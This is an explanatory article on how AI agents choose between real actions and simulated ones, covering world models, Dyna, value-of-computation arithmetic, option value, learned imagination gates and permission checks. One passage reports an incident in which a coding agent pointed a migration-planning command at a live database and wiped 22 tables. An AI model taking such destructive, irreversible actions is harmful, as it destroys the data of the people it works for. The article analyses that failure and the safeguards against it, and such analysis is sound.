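# When should an AI agent act in the world, and when should it only simulate acting?

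## What does it mean to gate an action that could also be imagined?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions one after another and observing the result of each. Some agents can either carry out a proposed action, which is a real step, or use a model of their surroundings to predict its result, which is an imagined step. An imagined step leaves the real surroundings unchanged. The gate is whatever decides whether a proposed action is carried out for real. It can be a fixed rule, a learned component of the agent, a second AI model or a person.

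The idea of imagining an action before taking it is older than AI research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and run them before acting. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, brought the idea into machine learning with Dyna, a class of programs that alternate between working on the world and on a learned model of it. Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, gave an agent a separate "manager" component to choose at each step between acting and imagining. Agents built on large language models now face the same choice when they edit code, browse websites and manage databases.

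Suppose a company stores each customer's full name in one column of a database table, and asks an agent to replace that column with two, for first name and surname. The agent has to write a migration, a file of commands that changes the structure of a database. This one adds two columns, splits each name between them and deletes the old column. The agent can run the migration on the live database, run it on a copy, or predict the result without running anything. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes versions of all three from Prisma, a company that makes database tools. Prisma's newest software works out a migration offline and lists the changes in advance. This is a dry run, which reports what an action would change without making the change. A planned service will either try the migration on a duplicate of the live database, or back up the live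 database and run the migration there. The duplicate is a sandbox, a copy or isolated part of a system where actions run but should have no effect outside.

### State, action, reward and world model

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The state is everything in the environment that affects what happens next, which here means the tables, their contents and the other programs that use them. An action is anything the agent can do to the environment, such as issuing a command. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. It might be positive when the new columns hold the right names and heavily negative when customer records vanish. The agent seldom sees the whole state. It receives an observation, such as the first hundred rows or an error message, and has to infer the rest. *A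 Definition and Roadmap for World Models* writes the environment's behaviour as P*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the current state sₜ and the action aₜ. The star marks the true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

A world model is the agent's stand-in for P*. The Shanghai article defines the term by reference to the physical world, which suits robots better than databases. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026), which follow Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, use "model" more broadly to mean anything that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. The broader sense is more useful here because a hand-written simulator, a trained neural network and a copy of the customer database can all provide such predictions.

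For agents that work through text, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state, such as a web page, the output of a terminal or another program's reply. Some of these models return the entire predicted state, while others return only what would change. For the migration, a model of the second kind might return "two columns added, one removed, forty names cut short".

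A rollout is a chain of imagined steps, each starting from the state predicted by the last. To imagine the whole migration, the agent predicts the table with the new columns, feeds that table back into the model to predict the result of splitting the names, and does the same for the deletion. Pascanu and colleagues also let their agent build trees, in which it could return to an earlier imagined state and try a different action. An agent that foresaw trouble with three-part names could go back to the state before the split and imagine another rule.

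### The loop

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, offer a compact notation, which they devised to test whether language-model agents make good use of a simulator. E is the real environment and W is the world model. At time t the agent has a trajectory Tₜ, the record of its actions so far and their results. Its policy A turns that record into a pair:

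(cₜ, aₜ) = A(Tₜ), where cₜ is either E or W.

At each turn, the agent picks an action aₜ and a place cₜ to apply it. If it picks W, the model returns a predicted state W(Sₜ, aₜ) and the real state does not change, so Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ. If it picks E, the action runs and the real state becomes Sₜ₊₁ = E(Sₜ, aₜ). Either way, the action and its result join the trajectory, and the agent chooses again. The loop ends when the real state meets the goal or the agent runs out of turns, so reaching the goal in a predicted state does not end it.

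Here is how the customer migration might go, with invented details:

| Turn | Place | Action | Result that joins the trajectory | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Split names at the first space, delete old column | Predicted: surnames of people with middle names come out wrong | Unchanged |
| 2 | W | Split names at the last space, delete old column | Predicted: all names correct | Unchanged |
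| 3 | E | Run the second version | Observed: "van Dyke" has lost its "van" | Changed |

The record has to label each result as real or imagined. Otherwise, the agent could later mistake a predicted table for an observed one. Imagined steps also use up turns, even when the simulation is perfectly safe. And because the loop as written always imagines from the current real state, it can only simulate single steps, not rollouts. Pascanu and colleagues removed this limit by letting their manager choose between acting and imagining the next step from any state imagined since the last real action.

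A copy of the database counts as W as long as actions on it don't affect the original. Qian and colleagues used a clone of the environment as the world model in their interactive tasks. An agent can be mistaken about whether its actions affect only the copy.

### Why imagine

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense. Deleting the old name column is irreversible if no backup exists, but the same command is merely tedious to repair if someone took a backup a minute earlier. The worst case is a trap, a state from which no later behaviour can recover a good outcome. Trial and error doesn't work against traps, because the agent can't recover from the first one it enters.

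In July 2026 a developer lost a live database to a command that should have belonged in W. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer reported that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did the damage while repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The agent was using a Prisma planning command. Madden explains that older versions of Prisma plan a migration by replaying all the earlier ones in a disposable "shadow database", which they empty at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, which moved the action from W to E and wiped all 22 tables. A Russian trade-press report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), lists user accounts, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries among the losses. The developer was able to restore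 or rebuild most of the data from backups and other sources, so on the definition above this was a damaging accident more than a trap.

The more everyday reason to imagine an action is that real trials use up limited resources. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of world models for agents, points out that trial and error wears out robots, and that there are too few physical robots to run many trials side by side. The customer database has a similar limitation, since twenty candidate migrations can run at once on twenty copies, but there is only one live database. Imagining uses resources too. Pascanu and colleagues had their agent steer a simulated spaceship and penalized it for each imagined step as well as for fuel, so it had to weigh the penalty for looking ahead against the consequences of a bad move.

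The survey's reasons do not include interference, but it should be a separate reason because a trial that is easy to run and fully reversible can still do harm while it lasts. An agent could run the migration inside a transaction, a group of commands that the database applies or cancels together, then inspect the result and cancel, leaving the table exactly as it was. But according to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a page in the manual of a widely used database, many changes to a table's structure take the strictest kind of lock. That lock blocks every other user of the table, including programs that only read it, and the database normally holds it until the transaction ends. If the company's website looks customers up in that table when they log in, nobody can log in while the agent inspects the result.

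A trial can also change what it measures. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* documents a command that estimates how much work a query will take without running it. With the ANALYZE option, the database runs the query and times each part. The timing adds overhead, which can make the query take significantly longer than it otherwise would.

### Why act

An agent eventually has to act to complete a task such as a migration. It is harder to decide whether to act earlier, while the agent could still keep simulating. That decision depends on what the agent would learn by acting.

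A real step returns true feedback, including facts that nobody thought to put in the model, such as the "van Dyke" in the table above. It could also reveal that an old billing program still reads the deleted column, which a prediction covering only the customer table would miss. Similarly, the database command EXPLAIN normally prints only an estimate of how many rows a query will return, but with the ANALYZE option it runs the query and prints the actual number beside the estimate.

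Real steps also supply the data that corrects the model. Each one yields a state, an action and the resulting state, which the world model has to learn to predict. Pascanu and colleagues trained their model on observations that the agent gathered while acting. One of Sutton's Dyna systems simultaneously learned by trial and error, learned a world model and planned with it, so real experience improved both its behaviour and its predictions. Even a good model needs new data. PostgreSQL, for example, bases its estimates on stored statistics about each table, which become outdated after large changes until the database samples the table again. An agent that only imagined would keep using the same model without correcting its errors, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none.

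### Choice and permission

In the loop above, the agent alone decides whether an action is real. Most deployed systems add a second decision, which people often confuse with the first. The planner chooses between E and W. If the policy produces the pair (E, aₜ), the action must then pass a permission check before the environment receives it. If the action fails the check, the real state stays the same, as it does after an imagined step, but the agent learns only that the action was refused and gets no forecast.

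Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, separates what the model tries to do from what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rules: "deny" blocks an action, "ask" triggers a confirmation (a request that a person approve the action before it runs), and "allow" lets it through. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match. The software around the language model enforces these rules, not the model itself. An instruction in the prompt to leave the live database alone affects what the model tries to do, but a matching deny rule blocks the command even if the model tries to run it.

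Planning and permission checks go wrong in different ways. A planner errs by trusting a bad prediction or by acting when it could have looked ahead. A permission check errs by blocking harmless actions or by allowing dangerous ones, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows. People confuse the two partly because a permission check can contain its own world model. For instance, a safety filter allows an action only if it predicts that a safe way back will remain afterwards. The filter uses this prediction to decide whether to veto an action the planner has already chosen, while the planner uses its own predictions to choose the action.

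In the July incident, the planner picked what looked like a planning command, and there was no safeguard in case it was wrong. Antipov blames both the model's mistake and the access arrangements, which let the agent run destructive commands on the live database with no isolation, restricted role or manual confirmation. A rule that refused the live address as a shadow database would have saved the tables even though the planner had misjudged which database its command would affect.

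### Real actions that only look

Some real steps gather information without changing anything that matters. Before imagining what a migration will do to names with three parts, the agent can count how many the table holds. In the notation, this is a step in E because the agent observes the answer instead of predicting it, but it leaves the customer data unchanged. Reading is often better than imagining or trying because it replaces a guess about the present state with a fact, though it cannot show what an untried command will do.

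Permission systems usually treat read-only steps leniently. Claude Code reads files and runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, while edits and most other commands need approval by default. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, lets a tool's author label it as read-only or destructive, so that the agent's software can decide whether to ask for confirmation. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest author can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. Even a tool that only reads can affect other work. In PostgreSQL, a plain read takes the weakest lock, but that lock still conflicts with the strictest one, so a long report on the customer table can keep the migration waiting until the report finishes.

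## When is it worth imagining before acting?

An imagined step takes time and computing power, and it is worthwhile only if the prediction leads the agent to a better action than it would otherwise have taken. Decision theorists first worked out how to measure this kind of benefit for information that comes from outside the agent. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) traces the question to Howard's work in the 1960s on how much a person should pay to learn something before making a decision. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after learning the fact, minus the value of the best choice without it. In the migration example, the company could ask the colleague who maintains the billing program whether the program still reads the old name column. The answer has no value if the company would run the migration either way.

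The value of computation applies the same idea to an agent's own thinking. According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed this in 1968, Good as a way to control how a chess program searches. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built a formal model of the choice and used it to guide a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition: the expected improvement in the agent's decision from running a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. If the agent will stop and act after a single computation c, this becomes

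VOC(c) = 𝔼[maxₐ U(a | result of c)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c)

Here U(a) is the value the agent expects from action a given its current beliefs, and U(a | result of c) is the value it expects after it sees the result of computation c. maxₐ gives the value of the best action, and 𝔼 averages over the possible results of c. If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and take the action that looks best.

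Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that a computation's value is never negative, leaving aside the resources it uses, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it was going to do. Tuisov also shows that the amount an agent learns can be a very poor guide to what the computation is worth. For example, a simulation might settle which of two equally safe migrations finishes a millisecond sooner, but the company would gain almost nothing from the answer.

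### What imagining can add

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats the value of computational information as a special case of the value of information. The formulas support this, since both compare the best choice before and after a result. But an agent choosing between a real step and an imagined one still has to consider whether the result would come from the world or from its own computation.

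A simulation works out a consequence of what the world model already contains, but the result can still surprise the agent. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo (2024) argues that a mind can gain new knowledge from elements it already has because minds with limited resources don't keep every conclusion ready and have to construct them on demand. In the migration, the agent's model already covered people with middle names, but the agent didn't work out that splitting at the first space would garble their surnames until it imagined the first step.

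Further imagining would not have exposed the "van Dyke" fault, because the model contained nothing about such surnames. Testing on a full copy of the database would have revealed it, but would not have revealed a fault in a program that runs elsewhere.

An agent can also imagine actions that it should never try. Hay and colleagues compare simulation with bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Every pull is a real action that costs the gambler money, whereas the computation needed for a simulation usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the simulated action is. Imagining the deletion of every table takes no more computation than imagining a harmless query. Hay and colleagues point out that search methods borrowed from bandit problems make poor use of this freedom, because they tend not to simulate actions that currently look poor.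 Those methods also have no rule for when to stop simulating and act.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful migration is worth 10 units to the company, a failed one costs it 200, and the chance of failure is 5%. Running the migration at once has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

Leaving the table alone is worth 0. An agent with no further information should not run the migration, even though it would succeed nineteen times out of twenty.

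Now suppose the agent can run a simulation that costs 1 unit. The simulation flags 90% of the migrations that would fail, which is a miss rate of 10%. It also wrongly flags 10% of those that would succeed. If the agent runs the migration only when no flag appears, the expected value is

0.95 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 200 − 1 = 6.55

The first term is the benefit from migrations that pass the simulation and succeed, the second is the damage from those that pass but fail, and the last is the resources the simulation uses. Since the best option before simulating was worth 0, the value of computation is 6.55.

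If the simulation catches only 20% of failures, the total falls to −0.45, which is slightly better than acting blindly but worse than declining without simulating. The simulation must catch 24.5% of failures to break even. Below 14.5%, it would be useless even if it used no resources, because the agent should decline whether or not a flag appears. At 14%, for example, the simulation still flags failures more often than successes, but that information cannot change the decision.

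| Cost of failure | Failures caught | Act at once | Simulate first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 9.25 | 7.525 | 0 | Act at once |
| 200 | 90% | −0.5 | 6.55 | 0 | Simulate first |
| 200 | 20% | −0.5 | −0.45 | 0 | Decline |
| 2,000 | 90% | −90.5 | −2.45 | 0 | Decline |

If a failure loses only 5 units, acting at once has an expected value of 9.25, compared with 7.525 for simulating first. The simulation uses 1 unit, and the rest of the gap comes from obeying its flags. False alarms make the agent give up successes worth 0.95 on average, while the failures it avoids would have lost it only 0.225. This is consistent with Tuisov's proof that a result cannot hurt, because the proof assumes an agent that knows when to ignore one. About 68% of flagged migrations would still succeed, so at these stakes the agent should run them anyway. It would then end up with 8.25,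 the value of acting at once minus the 1 unit used by an unnecessary simulation.

With the 90% simulation, imagining first is worthwhile when the loss from a failed migration is between about 43 and 1,510. Below that range, the agent does better to act at once. Above it, the harm from the one dangerous migration in ten that the simulation misses outweighs the benefit of all the successes, so the agent needs a much better check or should not act.

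All of this assumes that the agent knows how good its simulation is. An agent that believes its simulation catches 90% of failures will expect to gain 6.55 on average by simulating, so it will simulate. If the simulation actually catches only 20%, the agent loses 0.45 on average each time it simulates.

### How long to keep imagining

Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent should expect to run no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility each simulation uses up. In the example where a failure loses 200, perfect information is worth 9.5, because it would let the agent collect every success and avoid every failure. If each simulation uses up 1 unit, the agent should expect to run at most 9.5 of them. When a failure loses 5, perfect information improves on acting at once by only 0.25, so a simulation that uses up 1 unit isn't worth running, however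 accurate it is.

The limit holds only on average. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and a rival that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. If simulations of the rival keep producing nearly equal numbers of successes and failures, and each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a small enough amount, an optimal agent keeps simulating. It can lose more utility this way than it could gain from a better choice, although the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

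Working out the best sequence of computations is usually impractical. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that an exact answer would require considering every possible sequence of observations, so analysts usually assume that only one more test will take place. Hay and colleagues show that an agent using this one-step rule never continues computing when the optimal policy would stop, but it often stops too early because it can take several results to change its mind. Stopping too early is the worse mistake when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

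### The value of keeping a choice open

The worked example treats declining as final, but an agent can often reconsider later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) examined this possibility for land and introduced what economists now call option value or quasi-option value, the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

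Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. The future benefits depend on an unknown quantity θ, which the owner learns at the start of the second period. Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and B(1, θ) the benefit if it is developed. The option value is

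𝔼[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{𝔼[B(0, θ)], 𝔼[B(1, θ)]}

In the first term, the owner learns θ before choosing, while in the second the owner chooses using only averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who knows θ can still make the choice that looked best without it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even an agent that cares only about expected value should count it.

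OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that is equally likely to turn out ecologically precious or ordinary. Keeping it for two periods is worth 320 if it is precious and 60 if it is ordinary, so committing today to preserve it for good is worth 190 on average. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 in either case. Waiting to learn which kind of forest it is and then choosing is worth 230 on average, the midpoint of 320 and 140, so the option value is 40. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if the benefit exceeds 230, whereas an ordinary comparison would set the threshold at 190.

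Delay has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. An agent that declines a migration and reconsiders it an hour later with the same model and the same data gains nothing. Simulating during the delay is limited by what the model covers, while a fresh query or a colleague's answer adds facts. Suppose the colleague returns tomorrow and can say for certain whether the migration would fail. If failure costs 200, waiting is worth 9.5, so the company should accept almost any ordinary delay. If failure costs 5, waiting is worth only 0.25, and the company shouldn't accept a delay that costs more than that.

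Delay can also do damage. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. An agent repairing a database that is losing records has the same problem, and declining is then worth much less than 0. So "wait if the action is irreversible" is a good default, but it doesn't always hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and irreversibility favour waiting in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when the decision-maker is very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The size of the effect also varies. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

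Some choices also allow a middle course. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some of the standard conclusions need changing when an owner can develop part of the land. An agent can often act in part as well. Suppose the company keeps 1% of its customers in a separate regional database, and that a migration which would fail on the main database would also fail there, at a hundredth of the damage. Trying it there first costs 2 in the 5% of cases that fail and leads to the full benefit of 10 in the rest:

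0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4

That is well above the 6.55 from simulating, because a small real step reveals the truth and leaves most of the choice open. Taking a small step first works only if a smaller trial does less harm, and some actions, such as erasing the only backup, can't be tried at 1% scale.

### A gate learned from experience

These calculations need probabilities and costs that an agent seldom has. Even an agent that had them would still need to compute how best to think. Sezener notes that this can be harder than the original problem, so an agent that tried to do it perfectly might do worse than one that didn't try. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind instead trained neural networks to learn from experience how to make the choice.

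Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, built the first of these systems around a simulated spaceship that could fire its thrusters only once. The ship had to reach its mothership 11 time steps later while the gravity of up to five planets bent its path. Before firing, the agent could test proposed burns on a model, paying a price τ each time. Training minimized the total loss:

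total loss = task loss + τ × number of imagined steps

The task loss measured how far from the mothership the ship ended up. In scenes with five planets, an agent that fired immediately had an average task loss of 0.583. Agents that imagined a fixed number of times reduced this to 0.117 with a good learned model and 0.068 with a perfect simulator. Even a crude model lowered it to 0.375.

The agent did better still when it could choose how long to imagine. It imagined more in harder scenes, and its total loss was typically 11% lower than that of the best fixed-length agent when both used the good learned model, and 15% lower when both used the perfect simulator. Letting the agent choose between the good model and the crude one worked less well. It usually picked the good one, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best fixed-length agent.

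Pascanu and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with several real actions, in a system they called the Imagination-based Planner. It has four parts:

- The manager makes the choice between acting and imagining.
- The controller proposes the action, such as the direction and force of a burn.
- The imagination is the world model, which here predicts the reward as well as the next state.
- The memory condenses real and imagined results into a summary that guides the next choice.

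The parts train at the same time but on different signals. The world model learns from real steps, while the controller and memory learn to reduce the task loss, which combines fuel use with the ship's final distance from the mothership. Only the manager's loss also includes a penalty for each imagined step. The manager learns through REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries out choices and makes the ones followed by lower total loss more likely. A well-trained manager should therefore request an imagined step only where the step tends to reduce the task loss by more than the penalty. In effect, it learns a rough estimate of the value of computation without calculating the formula.

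In the main spaceship experiment, the agent had three burns and could imagine up to twice before each one. It often used the first two burns to reach open space, away from the planets' pull, and the last to head for the mothership. When imagining carried no penalty, task loss fell as the limit on imagined steps rose. As Pascanu and colleagues increased the penalty, the agent imagined less and eventually stopped, which raised its task loss. Chains of imagined steps worked better than single steps, and branching trees worked better still.

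### Newer gates and what they charge for

Later systems use similar gates on harder problems. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) describes one for answering spatial questions about images. A policy model votes several times on whether to skip imagining or call a world model, which can render what the camera would see after a few small movements. Language-model agents face the same choice when they can call a simulator as an optional tool, as in the tests by Qian and colleagues.

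*RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to self-driving cars. After each imagined step, one component estimates how much further steps would improve the driving plan, and a gate allows another step only if the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation. On a standard driving benchmark, the system averaged 2.40 of a possible four imagined steps and scored 90.8, compared with 89.5 for a version that stopped at random. Removing the component that decides when to stop lowered the score to 89.8.

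Lu and colleagues also tested every scene at each fixed depth. In 1,248 scenes the planner did best with no imagining at all, and its average score in those scenes fell from 89.9 to 88.4 when it imagined all four steps. Part of that drop comes from how they grouped the scenes, which was by whichever depth scored best. Still, a real planner can do worse with more predictions, since it may use ones it should ignore. Tuisov's guarantee doesn't apply here because a trained network isn't an ideal reasoner.

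All these spaceship and driving systems limit imagining because it uses computing. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that agents could use imagined trials "to ensure that their consequences are not disastrous", but their loss has no separate term for disaster. A bad burn leaves the ship farther from its target, and the next episode starts with a new ship. The driving system does estimate risk, and its planning score reflects safety, but its gate doesn't distinguish repairable harm from permanent harm. When imagining takes too much computing, these gates end the simulation and let the agent act, even if the action is irreversible.

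They also can't decline to act, which was the best option in two rows of the table above. Pascanu and colleagues' manager can only act or imagine, and Lu and colleagues' gate can only imagine further or hand over to the planner. That makes sense for a ship already drifting among planets or a car already in traffic, but an agent considering a risky migration can leave the database table unchanged.

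A designer could add a decline option and a large penalty for irreversible harm, like the 200 in the worked example, but the manager would still have to learn when that penalty applies. With REINFORCE, it learns that a choice is harmful only from episodes in which the agent made that choice and was penalized. Pascanu and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 rounds of 1,000 episodes each, or 100 million practice flights. Failed flights are harmless in a simulated solar system, but a manager trained the same way on a live database would have to destroy customer records before it learned to look ahead.

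## Why can imagining not replace acting?

An agent that practises in a world model can make mistakes without destroying customer records, but the quality of a learned model is limited by the real steps it was trained on. Much of the research on world models is about how much an agent can learn from its real experience before it has to act again.

### One real step, then n imagined ones

Sutton's Dyna systems apply the same learning rule to real and imagined steps. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a in s and then chooses as well as it can. All the estimates start at zero, and the agent repeats this loop:

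1. It observes the current state s and picks an action a, usually the one with the highest Q but occasionally a random one.
2. It carries out a for real and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It corrects its estimate: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].
4. It records in its world model that a in s led to r and s′.
5. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the recorded result and corrects its estimate as if the step had just happened. It does this n times.

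The expression in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the one based on the latest result. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. The discount factor γ slightly reduces a reward's value for each step of delay.

A standard textbook demonstration puts the agent in a maze of 47 squares, where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With a step size of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first arrival raises the estimated value of the final move from 0 to 0.1. An agent that doesn't imagine (n = 0) learns nothing about the move before that until it repeats it on a later trip, which raises that move's estimate to only 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. An agent that imagines can make the same correction without moving, then work backwards through the squares it remembers.

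Averaged over 30 runs, the agent took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance with n = 0, about five with n = 5, and about three with n = 50. Halfway through the second trip, the n = 0 agent had learned only the last move, while the n = 50 agent had learned good moves for much of the maze. But the first trip took about 1,700 steps for every value of n, because the agent's model contained no reward until it had reached the goal, so imagining could not help.

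In Dyna, the designer fixes a number n in advance, and the agent takes n imagined steps after each real one, whether or not looking ahead would be useful. The imagined steps start from randomly chosen remembered states, so they improve later decisions but don't preview the next action. A Dyna-Q agent therefore learns that an action is disastrous by taking it.

### Which model errors correct themselves

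Every entry in that model was correct because the maze never changed. Two other mazes show what happens when the model goes out of date.

In the first 1,000 steps of the blocked-path maze, the agent learns a short route around the right side of a barrier. That route then closes and a longer one opens on the left. The model still contains the short route, so the agent keeps planning to use it and finding it shut. For a while it wanders behind the barrier and gets no reward. Each failure corrects a false entry in the model, and eventually the agent finds the new opening.

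In the shortcut maze, a Dyna-Q agent first learned a long route around the left side. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route opened on the right while the old one stayed open, but the agent never found the shortcut. Its model contained no opening on the right, so more planning only made it less likely to go there. It took occasional random actions, but finding the shortcut required many in a row.

An agent tends to correct its model's overly optimistic predictions, because they lead it to try actions and see the real results. Overly pessimistic predictions can stay wrong indefinitely, because the agent avoids the actions that would disprove them. Suppose an agent's model predicts that a certain migration command fails on large tables, which was true until the company upgraded its database. The agent will keep avoiding the command, and simulating it with the same model will not reveal that it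 now works.

A modified agent called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. For each state and action, it counts the time steps τ since it last tried that action there for real. When it imagines the action, it replaces the predicted reward r with

r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. If κ is 0.001, for example, an action that the agent hasn't tried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.1. Because the bonus enters the imagined steps, planning passes its value back to earlier states, and the agent can carry out a long sequence of moves just to test one old entry. The agent earns nothing extra when it gets there, but it replaces the entry with a fresh observation.

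The bonus encourages real steps without accounting for danger. It grows fastest for actions the agent has been avoiding, some of which may be harmful. Even a self-correcting error is harmless only if the agent can recover from the action that corrects it. Walking into a closed passage wastes a few moves, but if the model wrongly predicts that a backup works, the agent finds out after deleting the original.

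### How small errors grow

Dyna-Q imagines one step at a time from states it has actually visited. In a longer rollout, an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a whole rollout is correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself once per step:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
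|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, errors are seldom independent. After one mistake, the model has to predict from a state that never occurred and may be unlike anything in its training data, so further mistakes become more likely. But some mistakes don't affect the plan, and others disappear when a later action overwrites them.

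Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, provide a rough check on the arithmetic. They trained two language models to predict the next board in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at once. Given every player's orders and the true current board, the larger model predicted the fifth board of a sequence exactly in 68.8% of cases. If that rate held at every step and errors were independent, a five-step rollout would end on the right board 15% of the time. When the model had to build on its own predictions, it ended on the right board 13.2% of the time. The smaller model was right 5.6% of the time, about half of the 12% that its own one-step rate implies.

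Exact match is a harsh test because one misplaced army makes the whole board count as wrong. When scored unit by unit, the larger model's score fell only from 97.9 to 94.1 out of 100 over the same five steps. A rollout's usefulness at that point depends on whether the agent's plan involves the misplaced army.

### How long a rollout should be

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how much a learner can rely on rollouts of a given length. Their agent learns its policy partly by practising inside a learned model. Each rollout branches off from a state that the agent visited for real and continues for k imagined steps. Dyna is the special case k = 1. Their result is a lower limit on how well the new policy will do in reality:

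η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max × [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1−γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1−γ) + kε_m′ / (1−γ) ]

- η[π] is the total discounted reward that the policy π would really earn.
- η_branch[π] is the total it earns under the branched scheme, with real steps before the branch and k imagined steps after it.
- r_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor.
- ε_π measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from those of the older policy that collected the real data. It is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions.
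- ε_m′ measures the model's error in the same way, as the expected gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones for a single step, in states that the new policy reaches.

The two terms with ε_π come from using old data. Rollouts begin from real states that the old policy reached, and the new policy might never reach them. These terms shrink as k grows, because a longer rollout gives the new policy more time to move to the states it tends to visit. The term with ε_m′ comes from the model's errors and grows with every imagined step, so a good rollout length balances these errors against those from old data.

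A little algebra shows where the balance lies. The two ε_π terms add up to γᵏε_π / (1−γ)², so increasing the length from k to k + 1 improves the limit only if

ε_m′ < γᵏε_π

Another imagined step is worthwhile only while the model's error is smaller than the discounted change in policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a policy change ε_π of 0.1, the best number of imagined steps is 16 if the model's error is 0.02, seven if it is 0.05 and three if it is 0.08. If the error is 0.1 or more, the best number is zero, and the agent should learn only from real steps.

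Janner and colleagues first derived a more cautious version, which allows for the model doing much worse on states the new policy reaches. It replaces ε_m′ with ε_m + 2ε_π, where ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's states. Since 2ε_π is always larger than γᵏε_π, imagining is never justified under this version, even with a model that is perfect on its training data. They instead justified using the model by measuring its error, training models on one policy's data and testing them on later policies. Error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models with more training data.

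The formula is more useful for showing how the number of imagined steps affects the bound than as a guarantee. In the example with a model error of 0.05, the amount subtracted falls from 20 r_max with no imagining to about 16.6 r_max with seven steps. But if rewards range from 0 to r_max, no policy can earn more than 10 r_max in total, so in both cases the formula guarantees only a negative total, which every policy exceeds anyway.

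Janner and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for short rollouts. They trained simulated robots with a method that, after each real step, runs many short rollouts from remembered real states and updates the policy 20 to 40 times. On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

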